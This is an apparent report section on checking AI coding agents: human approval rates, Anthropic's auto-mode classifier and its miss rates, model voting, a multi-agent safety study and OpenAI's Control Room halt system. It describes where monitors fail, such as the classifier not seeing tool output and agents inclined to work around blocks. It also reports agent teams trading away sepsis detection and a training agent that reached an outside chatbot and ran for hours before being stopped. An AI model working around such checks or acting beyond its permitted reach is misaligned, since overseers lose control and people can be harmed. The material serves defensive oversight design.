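Even narrow permissions leave an agent with some commands that can do harm. A firm can have a person approve these commands, have another model review them, or let the agent act and stop it if something goes wrong. The first two methods don't have to be fast, because the command waits for an answer. The third works only if the firm can stop the agent before the damage is done. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the script in September 2026 erased about 540 files a second.

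### How people respond to approval requests

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, a setting in which a model reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they accepted 97% by August 2026.

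A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfectly attentive user would accept nearly every request if only one action in 10,000 were harmful. A controlled experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

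Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up, probably contributed to this, because testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they approved about 83% even early on, which fatigue can hardly explain. Those early approvals could be due to automation bias, in which people accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. They could also be due to low stakes, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. People protecting their own database might look more closely. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that did better in it.

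Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust it, and how much time and energy they have.

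An attentive user may also lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens. The conventional one leaves out the action's arguments, the relevant policy, the earlier actions and their combined effect. Someone who sees only that an agent is about to use a deletion tool can't tell whether it will delete from staging or production.

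### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder without review. A separate model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions, including shell commands. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those.

The classifier's first pass alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, according to Anthropic. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. That 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

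In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. But it also hides facts that appear only in a tool's output, such as a listing showing that a folder is a link to the live project. The classifier is therefore better placed to catch a deletion that nobody requested than a requested deletion with the wrong target. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when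 it has too little information about the user's environment.

The classifier misses dangerous actions more often when the danger is less obvious. It missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with the testers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server administration tasks. Many of those actions were file edits, which the classifier never received. Neither figure is a good estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

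Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The difference supports automatic review, but a model graded the harm, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a checker misses 17% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 83 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 120 is real. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, the checker would still raise about 4,000 false alarms.

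Spending 30 seconds on each of the roughly 10,000 alarms would take one person 84 hours. If that person refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the testers did, the firm stops about 11 of the original 100.

Checking only irreversible actions helps a great deal. Suppose 10,000 of the actions are irreversible and 80 of the harmful ones are among them.

| | Check every action | Check only irreversible actions |
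|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions caught | 83 | 66 |
| Harmful actions the checker misses | 17 | 14 |
| Harmful actions it never sees | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.8% | 40% |
| Time to review the alarms | 84 hours | 83 minutes |

The 20 unchecked actions are reversible, so someone can still repair the damage if they notice it in time. But the firm has to know which actions are irreversible, and the disputed tool ratings described earlier show how hard that is. If the firm wrongly listed half of the 80 irreversible actions as reversible, the checker would catch only 33 of the 80.

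Small tests can make a reviewer look more precise than it would be in use, because harmful actions are more common in the tests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports on an automatic reviewer that judged 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. It referred ten to the user, including all seven, so 70% of its alarms were real. The other three were among the 11 actions that the task required. At that rate, a million harmless actions would produce about 270,000 false alarms.

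Auto mode avoids some of this burden by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so that the agent can look for a safer method. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. But an agent inclined to work around obstacles may treat the block as another obstacle. Anthropic instructs the agent not to do this, but that instruction has the same weaknesses as any other.

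### Voting before an action

A firm can also ask several models whether to carry out an action and go ahead only if most of them agree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three is wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

For five voters, it is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

Shared errors quickly reduce the benefit of voting. Suppose each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, but in 5% of cases the situation misleads all of them, and their other errors are independent.

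| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because all the voters fail together in 5% of cases. The errors in this example have a correlation of about 0.47, which is between the values that Begin and colleagues measured for agents on different models and for agents on the same model. Voting therefore works best against erratic mistakes, as the averaging experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggested.

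Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so simple agreement overstates their similarity. An older measure that they build on corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

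If the two models agree in this sense on 94% of questions, their similarity is 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or 0.67. Independent models would score 0. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how much probability they give them.

They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

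This matters for automatic review because the agent and its reviewer often come from the same company. Claude Code's original classifier, for instance, ran on a Claude model. A reviewer that would make the same mistake as the agent is likely to approve it. But Goel and colleagues tested older models on exam questions, so they didn't measure how often a reviewer shares an agent's mistake about a database.

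For irreversible actions, a firm could require all voters to agree. If three independent voters each approve 10% of harmful actions, a harmful action would get through 0.1% of the time. But if each voter also wrongly refuses 10% of harmless actions, the group would block 27% of harmless actions.

### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Adding agents can also reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told the agents that a missed case would be fatal and asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost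 below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most about five for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

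Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points. The evidence was much weaker in the news task, where the explanation held consistently for only one model.

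Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams on all five models back to the level of a single agent.

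The study tested only Claude models, and it tested difficult trade-offs rather than accidental deletions. It still gives a reason to make one agent or person responsible for checking the final result. If eight agents each check their own part of a database migration, they might all fail to check whether the whole migration targets the production database.

### How fast can anyone halt an agent?

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping the models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's status and refuses. The delay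 comes from a temporary store, or cache, of earlier authorisations, and OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

A halt that takes 35 seconds is too slow to have stopped the PocketOS deletion. At the speed of the September deletion, that is long enough to erase about 19,000 files. A faster halt might not have helped in either case, because Control Room cuts off the model but doesn't stop commands the model has already sent. The September script ran without further input from the model, so stopping it would have required ending the script itself or blocking its access to the disk.

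The 35 seconds also leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in September 2026 in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At 540 files a second, an agent could have deleted nearly 390,000 files in the first 12 minutes.

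Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its customers' agents. For customers' agents, OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* explains that automatic stopping depends on how the customer's program connects to the model. OpenAI can block the rest of a conversation for some types of connection but can only send an alert for others, and the monitoring system doesn't cover one older interface.

Halting is more useful against harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent sends one wrong refund a minute, stopping it within 35 seconds of the first complaint could prevent hundreds more.

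### Which mistakes each check can catch

The table applies the four kinds of check to mistakes described earlier. It assumes that a person or model actually examines the action.

| Mistake | Person approves | Another model reviews | Copies of the agent vote | Someone halts the agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking production for staging | Only if the screen identifies the database | Only if its input identifies the database | Only if most copies get it right | Too late if one command empties it |
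| Refunding $5,000 instead of $50 | Yes, if the screen shows the amount and currency | Yes, if it can see both amounts | Yes, if the error varies between runs | Only later refunds |
| Forgetting an order to wait | Yes, if the user remembers giving it | Yes, if it reads the original order | Unlikely if all copies read the same shortened record | Only later actions |
| Using a credential found in another file | Yes, if the screen shows where it came from | Often, since nobody authorised it | Unlikely if the model tends to do this | Only later actions |
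| Running a script that follows links into live files | Only by reading the script and knowing about the links | Only if it knows about the links | Only if most copies check for links | Only by stopping the script itself |

A person's main advantage over a second model as a checker is knowing what they want. If an agent has to guess which job "cancel my job" refers to, the user can say which one, while a second model would also have to guess. People also seem to consider some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger, but they evidently weren't approving plans automatically. For an action that could kill people or ruin a company, even a modest chance that somebody will object justifies a short delay.

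The case against asking about every action is that it uses up the attention that approval depends on. The theory of asking for help assumes that the mentor's answers are safe to follow, which is not true of someone who approves 86% of dangerous commands. Routine approval also added almost nothing to automatic review in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch. Frequent requests may also lead users to switch off the checks, as many already have.

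On this evidence, routine human approval is a weak safeguard, so a firm would do better to use automatic review for most actions that need checking and save its employees' attention for the few that nobody could undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But its experiment tested people on one dangerous request among many routine ones, so it doesn't show how well they would judge a rare request that clearly stated what they could lose. A firm could find out by occasionally planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers refuse.
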